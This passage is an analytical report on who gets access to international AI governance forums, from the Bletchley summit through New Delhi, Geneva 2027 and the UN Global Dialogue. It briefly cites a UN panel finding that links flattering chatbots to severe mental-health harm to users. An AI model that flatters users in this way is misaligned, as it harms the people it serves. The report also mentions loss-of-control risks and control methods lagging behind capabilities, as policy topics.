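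The Paris statement's phrase on market concentration is the most promising sign of civil society's influence. Deshmukh and colleagues report that many groups urged France to combine its plans for public-interest AI with action on competition. But President Macron was also using the summit to promote French AI companies, which had their own reasons to dislike the dominance of American ones, so France might have wanted the phrase without any consultation. The statement was also voluntary, so groups had no means of enforcing it even where it reflected their demands.

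Safety lost prominence as a subject in Paris, so the complaint that safety groups lost their place there is partly right. In Seoul, governments had planned to develop proposals before the Paris summit for the level of risk at which an AI model becomes unacceptable, but the Paris statement set no such thresholds. Alanoca and Okolo describe a shift from governance and safety towards innovation and national champions, against the background of President Trump's first months back in office.

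There is less evidence that France shut out the people who worked on safety. Velasco and colleagues wrote their memo before the Paris summit, and its thirty authors included staff of the Future of Life Institute and the French Center for AI Safety. They had discussed the summit series at a workshop with organisers of previous summits, and they recommended keeping its core focus on advanced AI. France still chose a broader agenda. Safety groups could make their case to influential people, much as Kak had done at Bletchley, but could not make the host adopt it. Only a guest list like Bletchley's would show whether these groups' share of the invitations also fell.

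### The case for small meetings

Clifford defended the size of the Bletchley summit by pointing to the small venue and the need for focused discussion. He denied that Britain wanted to "pull up the drawbridge" and said that companies with potentially dangerous systems needed proper scrutiny. Velasco and colleagues argue more generally that a large and diverse group may dilute the subject and struggle to agree on anything concrete.

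The best reason for a small meeting is probably that people speak more candidly. The organisers kept the press out of the Bletchley roundtables and published conclusions without saying who had proposed what. These were bolder than most ministerial statements. The group on loss of control thought that governments might need to restrict or even pause some AI development. Other participants suggested that companies should have to prove a model safe before releasing it. Privacy had the same advantage and drawback as in the closed CCW talks. Ministers could consider such ideas freely, but voters could not tell whether their own government had supported a pause.

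Small meetings can also be quick to organise. Clifford thought it remarkable that Britain had brought in China and won the agreement of 28 countries and the EU in ten weeks. The Seoul commitments followed only six months later. Paris was much larger and ended without American or British signatures, but the US government had changed in the meantime, so size is a poor explanation.

Several participants praised the presence of China. Martin argued that no AI rules could be called global without Beijing's signature, and assumed that Britain had obtained American consent before inviting it. China attended the larger sessions at Bletchley and Seoul, but the hosts left it out of the smaller ones. The talks on the second day at Bletchley were more sensitive and largely behind closed doors, according to eNCA's *Political and tech leaders tackle AI safety at inaugural summit*. China signed the statement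 in Paris, the largest of the three summits. Its participation is a good argument for letting hosts choose their guests, since another state could have blocked a controversial guest under a no-objection procedure, but not for keeping the meeting small.

The companies' presence is easier to justify. Clifford told TIME that governments had established channels for talking to each other but had lacked them for OpenAI and Anthropic. Private companies were building the most advanced AI, so officials needed to hear from them directly. This explains why Britain invited the leading developers, but not why it also invited Sony and Salesforce and no trade union.

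Velasco and colleagues propose rules that would make some of these choices permanent. The first track, on advanced AI, would consist of countries that meet published criteria, such as technical capability, and the leading AI companies, possibly as observers. Their list of potential members includes the EU and fifteen countries, none of them in Africa or Latin America. The second track, on AI in the public interest, would admit a broader range of countries and views.

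The paper, two of whose authors worked at Google DeepMind, says that civil society groups bring essential perspectives but gives them no place in the first track. A government left out under this scheme could argue that it met the criteria, while an NGO would have no criteria to meet and would still depend on an invitation.

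## The New Delhi summit of 2026 and the plans for Geneva in 2027

India opened the fourth AI summit to the public in February 2026, which no earlier host had done. Its IT ministry counted about 600,000 visitors in New Delhi and more than 900,000 views of the live streams, according to LatestLY's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with landmark global declarations* (2026). The Paris summit had drawn more than 1,000 people a year earlier. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, reported more than 500 sessions with over 3,250 speakers and panellists.

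On those figures, about one visitor in 185 spoke. Most of the others probably came for the expo, a trade fair with more than 300 exhibits. Outlook Business' *India AI Impact Summit* reports that visitors only had to register through an app or scan a code at the entrance. The session and speaker counts may be planned rather than actual figures, because The Pioneer's *AI summit showcases inclusive vision* (2026) had already given the same counts when the summit opened.

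### Getting onto the programme

Anyone could enter the expo, but an organisation that wanted to hold a session in the official programme had to apply online to IndiaAI, an initiative of the IT ministry. The call for proposals was open to organisations from any country, but they had to hold the session in person at Bharat Mandapam, the main venue, between 16 and 20 February.

A separate call covered events before the summit. Organisers who wanted official affiliation described the event's format, subject and conditions for taking part, and explained how it met the criteria. IndiaAI reviewed these applications as they arrived. The government made the final decisions on both kinds of event, as the ITU does for AI for Good's programme.

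Official events before the summit were often only partly open. The think tank Carnegie India held one with India's foreign ministry in Delhi in December 2025. According to Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025*, more than 1,200 people followed the public sessions and just over 200 took part in closed sessions. The same week, IndiaAI and a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras held an event in Chennai on safe and trusted AI. LatestLY's *IIT Madras, IndiaAI Mission to host global conclave on safe, trusted AI* mentions that the programme included a closed working group meeting.

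India had set up seven thematic working groups, as well as expert engagement groups. The working groups published their results on IndiaAI's website, and the leaders' declaration acknowledges their work without adopting their recommendations. The groups probably had more influence on the voluntary projects that governments launched at the summit. Hickok and colleagues note that several of these projects emphasise cooperation with people outside government.

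Travel to New Delhi was a further obstacle. Some hotels were charging $6,000 a night. IndiaAI told delegates with ordinary passports from eligible countries to apply online for a conference visa. Overseas Citizens of India, who are mostly people of Indian origin with foreign passports, normally need no visa, but to attend as delegates they had to get permission from the home ministry and submit an accreditation letter from the summit's secretariat. Many AI researchers abroad are of Indian origin, so this requirement gave the government an additional check on people it presumably wanted to attract.

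### A count of the organisers

The day before the summit opened, Apar Gupta published *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026), an analysis of 793 public events on the summit's agenda. Gupta is a lawyer and the founding director of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group. According to the analysis, government bodies, including the IT departments of several Indian states, helped organise about 40% of the events, and multinational companies and industry associations organised about another 35%. That left roughly 200 events for everyone else, including universities, civil society and international organisations.

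Gupta also did what he calls a rough keyword analysis of the agenda. Words such as "innovation", "growth" and "productivity" appeared throughout, but "human rights", "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of the high-level plenaries.

These figures describe only the published plan, and Gupta does not explain how he classified events with more than one organiser. A session that a ministry ran with a university could have counted as a government event. His total is also much higher than the official figure of just over 500 sessions. If the difference consists mainly of product demonstrations, companies would have had a smaller share of the debates.

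A count of sessions by organiser also does not show how much their content differed. At a session on AI and public services, Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO, warned that a few countries and languages dominate the most important AI models. She called on governments to regulate AI as well as use it. At another session, the podcaster Raj Shamani predicted "solo unicorns", very large businesses each run by one person using automation.

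The main result is still believable because it does not depend on an exact count. Even if Gupta overstated the combined share of government and industry by ten percentage points, the two would still have organised almost two thirds of the events. Alanoca and Okolo cite the foundation's mapping as confirmation that the organisers left little room for questions about power and accountability. Their reading is reasonable, but it rests on the same count and adds no independent evidence.

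### The leaders' day

The summit became much less open on Thursday 19 February, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and company executives. Under the IT ministry's instructions for that day, reported in Asianet Newsable's *Bharat Mandapam event* (2026), the expo stayed closed, even to registered delegates and exhibitors, and the convention centre admitted only people with invitations. Hickok and colleagues report that civil society was not allowed to attend.

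The expo had also restricted entry on the Monday, so the public could visit it on at most three of the five scheduled days.

The closure also affected people from small companies who had only an expo badge, so India did not single out civil society. Security is an obvious reason to keep crowds away from heads of state, but it does not explain why the government invited the heads of large AI companies and not, say, a few union leaders, whom the police could have checked just as easily.

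The executives also had their own roundtable. Before the summit, Gupta objected that the "CEO Roundtable" and the "Leaders' Plenary" had no counterpart for labour leaders, human rights defenders or marginalised communities. The roundtable gave companies a prominent event and access to heads of state, while civil society had panels and workshops that leaders could ignore. Modi posed for photographs that Thursday with chief executives, all men and most from large American technology companies.

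The New Delhi summit admitted hundreds of thousands of people but kept civil society out of its meeting of leaders and executives. That meeting was less open than its equivalent at Bletchley, which three people from civil society had joined on the second day.

Alanoca and Okolo argue that misleading claims go unchallenged when civil society is missing. They cite Sam Altman of OpenAI, who played down AI's energy use at the summit by saying that training a human also takes a lot of energy. The remark became public and critics could answer it, as Alanoca and Okolo did, but an immediate answer would have been more useful to an official who had to form an opinion that day.

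### The last panel and the calendar

One of the summit's sharper discussions of corporate power took place in the last session of the last day, in a room far from the centre of events. The panel included Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, and Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI. According to Alanoca and Okolo, it was the summit's only all-women panel. Hao said that one of the biggest risks was companies' control over how people talk about AI. She said that OpenAI's Sam Altman might support "regulation", but that by this he mostly meant voluntary standards.

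The slot mattered because nothing Hao or Nelson said could have changed the declaration by then. Leaders finalised it in their sessions on 18 and 19 February and published it on the 21st, according to NDTV's *85 countries rally behind New Delhi Declaration*. Some panel has to come last in a programme of 500 sessions, so this one case does not prove that the organisers deliberately gave their critics a poor slot. A better test would compare the times and rooms of all civil society sessions with those of company sessions.

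Nelson also complained about the dates. Lunar New Year fell on 17 February, and Ramadan began a day or two later. Many people in China and in Muslim countries therefore had to choose between the summit and their families. The clash probably affected small organisations more than governments, which can order officials to travel. China still endorsed the declaration. Nobody has counted the people who stayed at home, so it's hard to say which arguments went unheard.

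### What civil society discussed and what leaders endorsed

The largest civil society gatherings took place early in the week. They were organised by the Global Network Initiative (GNI), an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, academics and investors, and the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi. Hickok and colleagues work for these two organisations, so their account of the summit partly describes their own project.

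On 16 February, nearly 300 people attended a forum that Global Network Initiative reserved for participants from outside governments and companies. The next day, more than 400 attended a public meeting that India recognised as an official satellite event. Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026* adds that the project paid for about 48 academics and civil society experts, mostly from poorer countries, to travel to New Delhi. This funding probably made more difference to them than the summit's open registration.

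The public meeting brought civil society together with officials from Brazil, Denmark, France, Germany, India, Kenya and South Africa, and representatives of companies such as Amazon, Anthropic and Google. According to CADE's *Multistakeholder AI governance event held in New Delhi*, participants discussed local data, multilingual AI and the role of poorer countries in governing AI. They also wanted safety measures to cover everything from data collection to compensation for people harmed by AI systems, a broad idea of safety that concerns present harms more than loss of control.

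AI safety researchers could also attend AI Safety Connect, one of several events outside the main programme. Another was the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium (PAIRS). Alanoca and Okolo think such events are becoming more established as the official summits narrow their focus.

IT for Change, an Indian organisation that works on technology and social justice, wanted more than safeguards against particular harmful uses of AI. At one of its events, participants tried to identify political, economic and ecological conditions that every AI system should meet. The Australian government co-organised another event, on public control of data.

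The leaders' declaration took up some of these subjects more fully than others. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* summarises its principles, and Hickok and colleagues assess its contents:

| Subject | Who raised it | Treatment in the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI for poorer countries | The GNI meeting and many official sessions | A central theme, with fair sharing of benefits and wider access to AI resources |
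| Participation by civil society | The GNI meeting | Support in general terms |
| Safety | The GNI meeting, AI Safety Connect and the Chennai event | A call for trustworthy AI |
| Human rights | IT for Change and others | Inadequate, according to Hickok and colleagues |
| Corporate power | Hao | Only indirect, through national sovereignty and access to resources |

The first row is the best match between civil society's concerns and the leaders' text, but it is weak evidence that civil society influenced the text. Modi had announced the summit's goals in Paris a year earlier, and India had its own reasons to emphasise access, so civil society groups with the same priorities were supporting their host's position.

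Groups raised human rights in front of officials from several governments two days before leaders finished the New Delhi declaration. The text still dealt with the subject poorly, so access to officials was evidently not enough. The declaration also has no mechanism for checking whether anyone keeps its voluntary commitments.

The breadth of support for the declaration probably explains its wording better than the closed negotiations do. The ministry counted 92 endorsements from countries and international organisations, including China and the United States, which had refused to sign the Paris statement. A text acceptable to both governments was unlikely to contain strong language on surveillance or the power of American companies, even if every rights group in New Delhi had joined the negotiations.

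The declaration's emphasis on sovereignty could in principle address Hao's worry about corporate power, because a country with its own models and computing power depends less on a few foreign companies. But Hickok and colleagues point out that American companies have started to use the word "sovereignty" to sell their products, and warn that poorer countries may end up renting models from them.

### Views of the summit's openness

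IndiaAI's call for proposals described the summit's aim as bridging the global AI divide through "concrete multilateral action" and wide participation. By the government's own measures, the summit succeeded. More than 100 countries sent delegations, nearly all the major AI powers endorsed the declaration, and *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported a $200 billion boost. That last figure reflects commercial success more than progress in debating risks.

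Some critics of the leaders' day also thought that New Delhi was an improvement. Nelson welcomed the end of the invitation-only format. Hickok and colleagues credit India with new opportunities for researchers and civil society from poorer countries. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) reports that people from five regions said at an online workshop in May 2026 that organisations from these countries had taken part in a way they had not at earlier summits.

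Amnesty International was much harsher. Its research director, Erika Guevara Rosas, said strong engagement on rights with civil society and affected communities was "woefully absent from the start", and called the summits largely irrelevant to binding protection. In Amnesty's *Global/India*, she also accused world leaders of praising India's technology while ignoring its use of facial recognition and automated welfare decisions.

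More than 100 civil society organisations and independent experts took part in the official satellite event, which is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of Amnesty's phrase "woefully absent". The complaint makes more sense if it concerns influence, or groups that criticise the host. Gupta found few Indian civil society organisations on the programme and linked this to pressure on those that work on human rights. Telangana's IT department was among the state IT departments that organised sessions. Amnesty had reported in 2024 that an automated system in Telangana was wrongly cutting thousands of people off from food and other support.

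India therefore seems to have most welcomed groups that worked on its theme and whose criticism was not about India. Nobody has published a list of rejected proposals, which would show whether the organisers turned down critics or critics chose not to apply.

### Preparations for Geneva

On the day civil society was absent, Switzerland announced that it would host the next summit in Geneva. Swiss President Guy Parmelin spoke at a high-level session with Modi and Brazil's president, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The next day Thomas Schneider, a senior official at the Swiss communications office, told a wider audience that Switzerland had not yet chosen a focus and would "discuss and develop this together with you all" (Schneider, 2026, in *From New Delhi to Geneva*).

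The first consultation was only partly open. On 1 April 2026, Schneider and a colleague from the foreign ministry helped moderate an invitation-only roundtable in Zürich. Anyone could also send written comments, and 52 of the first 55 submissions had substantial content. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarises both. The most prominent subjects were open digital infrastructure that would reduce dependence on a few providers, and the effect of AI on security, humanitarian law and human rights, including its military use. Contributors also asked Switzerland to be transparent about how it sets the agenda, selects participants and uses the advice it receives.

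The communications office then co-hosted the May workshop, where more than 65 people discussed the plans. Participants wanted the summit to be based on human rights and to address near-term harms, such as biometric surveillance, as well as the risks of frontier AI. They also asked for a public register of commitments, with a named owner and a deadline for each. They most often asked for travel funding and help with visas, which people from poorer countries called a prerequisite.

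In August the Swiss government chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. It appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations. The priorities could cover nearly everything that people had asked for, but they do not mention human rights or military AI. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the communications office BAKOM, says the framework is deliberately open so that it can adapt to events.

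The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, the convention centre that hosts AI for Good. Before then, a series of events called "Road to Geneva" is to include consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. Organisers can submit events through the summit's website. One approved event, a conference on AI sovereignty near Lausanne, was scheduled for 10 November 2026, according to C4DT's *AI Sovereignty*.

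The Geneva summit's dates avoid Lunar New Year and Ramadan. Switzerland announced them almost a year in advance, which gives people more time to apply for visas and raise money. The summit will run alongside AI for Good and the next PAIRS symposium, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, so one flight could cover all three, though attendees would still have to pay for hotels in one of the world's most expensive cities.

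Switzerland has not promised the travel fund that the May workshop asked for. Its officials said that hearing people from poorer countries was a priority, but the main event has a budget of only about CHF 6 million, and the government mentioned no help with travel or visas in its August announcements. The hypothetical NGO in Maputo might therefore find it easier to influence the preparations online than to attend the summit.

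The government has been clearer about sponsors, saying that their contributions will not influence the summit's "strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes" (Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026)). Critics could hold the organisers to this promise if there were another dispute like the one over Birhane's slides at AI for Good. But the promise does not cover priorities that the government shares with business.

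In September, Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for the summit, told a forum in Bern that the main aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). The report on the April consultation had warned against a mere showcase for national prestige, although it also supported more investment. The forum's host, digitalswitzerland, an association that promotes digital business in Switzerland, is an official partner of the summit and plans a major side event, according to its announcement *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*.

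In July, Rösti also addressed the UN Global Dialogue on behalf of about forty governments in the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland chaired in 2026. He called for processes that genuinely include people outside government and said that the UN should set an example. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) also reports his warnings about arbitrary surveillance and disinformation.

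The August announcements do not specify who may attend the two main days or how Switzerland will select participants. They name civil society among the groups that the summit will bring together, but that description would also have fit the New Delhi summit. Hickok and colleagues want governments, companies and civil society to deliberate in the same sessions rather than on separate tracks. If Switzerland instead reserves a day for leaders and executives, as India did, civil society will miss half of the summit, compared with a fifth in New Delhi.

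## The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance and its scientific panel

Unlike the AI summits, the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance has a written mandate, but the mandate leaves most decisions about access to the organisers.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or resolution 79/325, created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. States adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. Its first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Panel's 40 members write a yearly report and present it at the Dialogue.

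### What the resolution includes and leaves out

For each session, the president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write the summary. The first co-chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, their countries' ambassadors to the UN.

The resolution sets few rules for participants other than governments. It describes the Dialogue as "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders" and gives them a joint plenary meeting. It also encourages governments, companies and foundations to pay for travel by participants from developing countries, provided that the contributions are public. It does not require consultative status or set up a no-objection procedure, but it also does not guarantee any organisation admission or a turn to speak. If the organisers turned an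 NGO away, it could not point to a rule they had broken.

Military AI is outside the mandate, and states strengthened the exclusion as they negotiated. The second draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), mentioned the subject only in a remark that the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement behind the Dialogue, concerned the "non-military domain". The third draft applied the limit to the resolution itself. The fourth, dated 17 July 2025, extended it to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the Assembly kept that wording.

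Under this division, the hypothetical NGO in Maputo would have to take its research on military drones to the Geneva weapons talks. It could bring its research on image labellers to the Dialogue, but would have to be careful about mentioning what the images were for.

A speaker as senior as the Secretary-General could ignore the resolution's limit to non-military AI. António Guterres warned at the opening that AI chips designed for civilian use were moving to the battlefield, where "killer robots" were already the norm, according to UNOG Newsroom's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Few others seem to have raised the subject. Aneja and Gupta (2026), of the research organisation Digital Futures Lab, found in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the use of AI in war and domestic surveillance were largely missing from the Dialogue. The resolution explains the absence of war but not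 of surveillance, because civilian surveillance was within its scope and human rights was one of its topics.

### Registering for Geneva

States, UN bodies, NGOs, universities, companies and other organisations could attend. CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* gives 25 June 2026 as the registration deadline, eleven days before the opening.

Applicants used an online form. The United Nations registration page divided participants into "Government, Private Sector, Academia, and Others", so civil society had no separate category, though the list of required documents mentioned NGOs. Everyone uploaded a passport or identity card. An NGO, university or company also provided a nomination letter on headed paper, signed by its head or the relevant department. Governments sent a diplomatic note listing their delegations, and journalists used a separate form.

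Nobody could register as a private individual. A worker who labels images in Maputo could attend only if an organisation nominated her, even if the discussion was about her working conditions.

The "event organizers", probably UN staff, then reviewed each request and decided whether to confirm it. The Dialogue has a joint secretariat of the ITU, UNESCO, the UN's technology office and the Secretary-General's office, and the ITU and UNESCO coordinated it for this session. The published procedure had no stage at which states could object. A government could still have complained privately to the secretariat, but there is no way to check whether any did because nobody has published a list of refusals.

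This procedure was far quicker than applying for consultative status. An AI safety group founded in January 2026 could have registered with a letter from its director, although it was far too young for consultative status. The late deadline was little help to people who needed a Swiss visa, because few could get one in eleven days. Five civil society coalitions later asked the secretariat to help participants with visas, especially those from poorer countries (Global Network Initiative, *Civil Society Read Out Report*, 2026).

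The organisers gave no breakdown of attendance by category, and even the total is uncertain because sources give four different figures. Tammsaar gave journalists one on the first day, according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an automatic transcript. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) gave another in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* contains a third. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that the co-chairs gave a much lower figure on 8 July.

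| Source | Participants | Countries | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tammsaar, 6 July | More than 4,000 | Not clear | 1,800 "entities" |
| EEAS | Over 4,200 | More than 170 | Not given |
| CADE | More than 3,000 | 163 | More than 1,000 outside government |
| Both co-chairs, 8 July | 2,200 | Over 100 | Not given |

The higher figures may count registrations and the lower ones attendees, but nobody has explained the difference. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* also gives a figure of 163 countries, which is probably the most reliable number in the table.

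Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) breaks down attendance at a follow-up meeting in Geneva on 8 July. Of the 180 participants, 70 came from civil society, 19 from governments and 17 from industry. The meeting was mostly about human rights, so these figures are a poor guide to who attended the Dialogue.

### Who got the floor

eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists an hour on the first morning for the scientific panel's report, followed by two hours for governments and then one hour for other stakeholders. At three minutes each, twenty speakers could have spoken in that last hour, or one for every fifty of the outside organisations CADE counted. López told journalists at midday that stakeholders were still asking to speak when she left the hall.

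More people could speak in the thematic discussions, one for each of the four themes. Each discussion had two moderators, one from a government and one from outside government. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reports that the Dialogue's co-chairs invited both states and stakeholders to express interest in moderating. The United Nations asked states to propose a minister, a head of government or someone of similar rank, and other organisations to propose a senior representative. It extended the deadline to 28 May. CADE's *UN begins organising thematic leadership for AI governance summit* explains that those selected would also contribute to the agenda and help balance participation between regions and groups.

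Civil society had a chance to shape a session as well as speak in it, which no CCW rule offers. The role disappointed some participants. The five coalitions asked the organisers to explain these moderators' role more clearly and called for "a genuine and facilitative Co-Chair role" at the next Dialogue. Participants in the follow-up meeting also wanted clearer selection criteria.

Anyone else who wanted to speak on a theme had to sign up in advance, according to the United Nations description of the first discussion. The coalitions asked the secretariat to tell people explicitly when it had put them on a speaker list, which suggests that the lists caused confusion. They also asked it to announce changes to panels at least two weeks ahead. The discussions on AI's opportunities and on divides between countries took place at the same time on Monday afternoon, so an NGO with a single representative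 had to choose between them.

A civil society speaker, Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), gave a keynote at the closing plenary, which included a high-level governmental segment. APC (2026) published the keynote the next day. Civil society had been absent from the leaders' day in New Delhi five months earlier.

Tammsaar counted 24 side events. Aneja and Gupta report that long-standing civil society concerns, such as the concentration of power in a few technology companies, were prominent in some of these events and in the scientific panel's report. This suggests that the main discussions gave corporate power less attention, though a full comparison would require reading the transcripts.

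### What 1,500 submissions put first

López and Tammsaar invited written submissions in a letter of 18 March 2026, according to South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). They received more than 1,500 from organisations and individuals. Aneja and Gupta report that civil society sent more than any other group and that over half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa.

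The form asked respondents for their region and stakeholder category. It also asked what would make the Dialogue a success, with answers limited to 300 words (reproduced in OECD, 2026). Respondents then chose up to four priorities from the topics in resolution 79/325 (see the form completed by CCG and GNI, 2026).

ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with infrastructure, skills and access to AI. Most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high, as did AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural and linguistic implications. In more than 500 submissions, about a third of the total, contributors asked for the process to continue after July.

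The same form went to ministries, companies and campaign groups, and their priorities differed. The responses are unusually direct evidence of how these groups frame risk, since participant lists show only who attended. Governments as a group were most interested in unequal access, the subject on which civil society and the leaders' text had agreed most closely in New Delhi.

The result has several weaknesses, though. The ITU's summary contains no percentages, so safety may have ranked above capacity-building by a wide margin or by only a few answers. "Most other groups" implies at least one unnamed exception. Respondents chose to take part, and a submission from a federation with a million members counted the same as one from a single person. Even if all 193 member states had each sent one, they would have made up less than 13% of the total.

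The biggest problem with the ranking is that "safety" covers different concerns. Respondents could choose "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" because they feared losing control of advanced systems, or because they worried about fraud or faulty medical software. The five coalitions describe sexual deepfakes and other technology-based violence against women as "safety failures in their own right". A women's rights group and an institute that studies superintelligence could therefore choose the same option while wanting governments to do different things, so the ranking does not show that most groups outside government put loss of control first.

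The form also had no option for war or corporate power, so the ranking could not show how many people who chose a topic such as accountability were worried about corporate power.

The open answers show more about how respondents framed the issues. The computer industry association CCIA (2026) wanted companies to take part "on equal footing with governments". The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) called on governments to recognise that poorer countries bear most of the long-term costs of the digital economy. It also called for "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle under which all countries share a duty but some owe more.

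Not all civil society groups put safety ahead of capacity-building. The Global South Alliance asked for better financing and a roadmap for building capacity in each country (GSA, 2026). CCG and GNI wanted dedicated funds for governments and civic groups in poorer countries. These requests resemble governments' top priorities, so the tendency for states to emphasize capacity-building and non-state groups to emphasize safety is only a tendency.

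### From submissions to summary

The Dialogue's four themes came from the resolution. Tammsaar told journalists that he and López had "compressed" the resolution's seven prescribed topics into four clusters. Since the submission form used the same topics, respondents could rank the agenda items but could say that a subject was missing only in the open question.

The co-chairs' summary identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out. They match the themes only in part:

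| Theme | Topics from resolution 79/325 | Closest area of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications | AI's promise for development, weighed against its risks |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity gaps; open-source software, data and models | Investment, cooperation and access to technology |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe systems; compatible approaches to governance | International cooperation on compatible approaches |
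| Human rights | Human rights; transparency, accountability and oversight | Human rights throughout the AI life cycle, particularly protection of children |

The first priority of most groups outside government has no area of convergence of its own. The third theme combined safety with the compatibility of national rules, but only compatibility clearly became an area. Governments' first priority, capacity building, got an entire area and part of another, since the first area calls for building capacity as well as access.

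The co-chairs were recording agreement, so they may have judged that governments did not agree on safety. Statements at the meeting offer some support for this. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House adviser Katie Strickland emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty, while the EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom. But some governments did want practical work on safety. In the safety discussion, Costa Rica proposed compatible incident reporting and risk classifications before the 2027 session, according to the United Nations transcript.

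The five coalitions published their own account on 31 July. They asked for the summary also to call for bans or moratoria on uses such as mass biometric surveillance and social scoring, adopt a precautionary approach to developing AI, and state explicitly that international human rights law already covers AI. The four areas mention human rights but include none of these demands. Two ambassadors wrote the summary without negotiation, so no government could formally veto the coalitions' wording, but the coalitions depended entirely on the ambassadors to include it.

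Child protection features in the third area of convergence, although resolution 79/325 does not mention children. Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge at the opening. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, told journalists that the failure to protect children quickly enough kept her awake at night. Tammsaar, who was also president of UNICEF's executive board that year, gave a similar answer. G7 leaders had already called for a safer digital space for minors in June. Civil society groups had also worked on the issue, but its powerful supporters are the more obvious explanation for its place in the summary.

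### How the UN chose its scientists

The resolution required the Secretary-General to hold an open call with published criteria and recommend 40 candidates to the General Assembly, which appointed the members. The main criterion was expertise in AI and related fields. The list also had to balance regions and genders, and no more than two members could share a nationality or an employer. UN employees were ineligible. Every candidate had to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.

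Governments could nominate candidates for the panel, whom the Secretary-General had to give "due consideration", and they made the final decision in the General Assembly. But the Assembly can decide by majority vote, so a single government could not remove a name from the list, as it could under a no-objection procedure.

More than 2,600 people applied to join the Panel, and the Assembly approved its members in 2026, according to Global Partners Digital. Members serve for three years in their personal capacity. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, who both signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines before joining.

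The preliminary report came out about a week before the Dialogue. According to Tanner and colleagues, it estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. It estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It also documented links between flattering chatbots and severe harm to users' mental health.

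A warning in the Panel's scientific report can have more influence than one in an NGO's statement. The Panel had an hour in the opening plenary, which every delegation could attend, and it will return with a new report each year. It can also discuss its work with the whole General Assembly up to twice a year. López said governments would use both the Panel's report and the co-chairs' summary as the basis for what they try to agree in 2027. Diplomats can dismiss an NGO's warning by calling the NGO a lobby group, but it is awkward for them to say this about experts their own governments helped appoint.

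Some evidence suggests that the report had this effect. Tanner and colleagues organised a discussion among policy experts on 23 July, where participants said the report had given the UN an account of AI that went beyond capacity-building to include safety and security. Loss of control thus reached a forum whose member states had ranked another issue first, though the four areas of convergence did not include it as a separate area.

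The Panel's authority also limits what it can say. Under the resolution, its reports should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and Bengio and Ressa made no recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. An NGO can name a company and demand a ban, and Bengio told the Security Council in September that AI companies could slow down if they wanted to. The Panel as a whole has been more cautious. Aneja and Gupta complain that the report and the Dialogue seldom identified who was responsible for the harms they discussed.

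Tanner and colleagues cite an article by Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and others, published two days after the presentation, which argued that the report did not establish the Panel's independence. Participants at the follow-up meeting in Geneva urged policymakers to act on harms that rights groups had already documented instead of waiting for scientific consensus.

Organisations can reach the Panel without accreditation, because its task is to assess existing research and it may consult outside experts informally. A careful survey of image labellers by the group in Maputo might reach more governments through a citation in the Panel's report than through a speech on Monday afternoon. This route favours organisations that can produce research to academic standards. Aneja and Gupta want evidence from affected communities to have the same standing as the high-level scientific process, which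 would help groups that cannot produce such research.

### Verdicts on the first session

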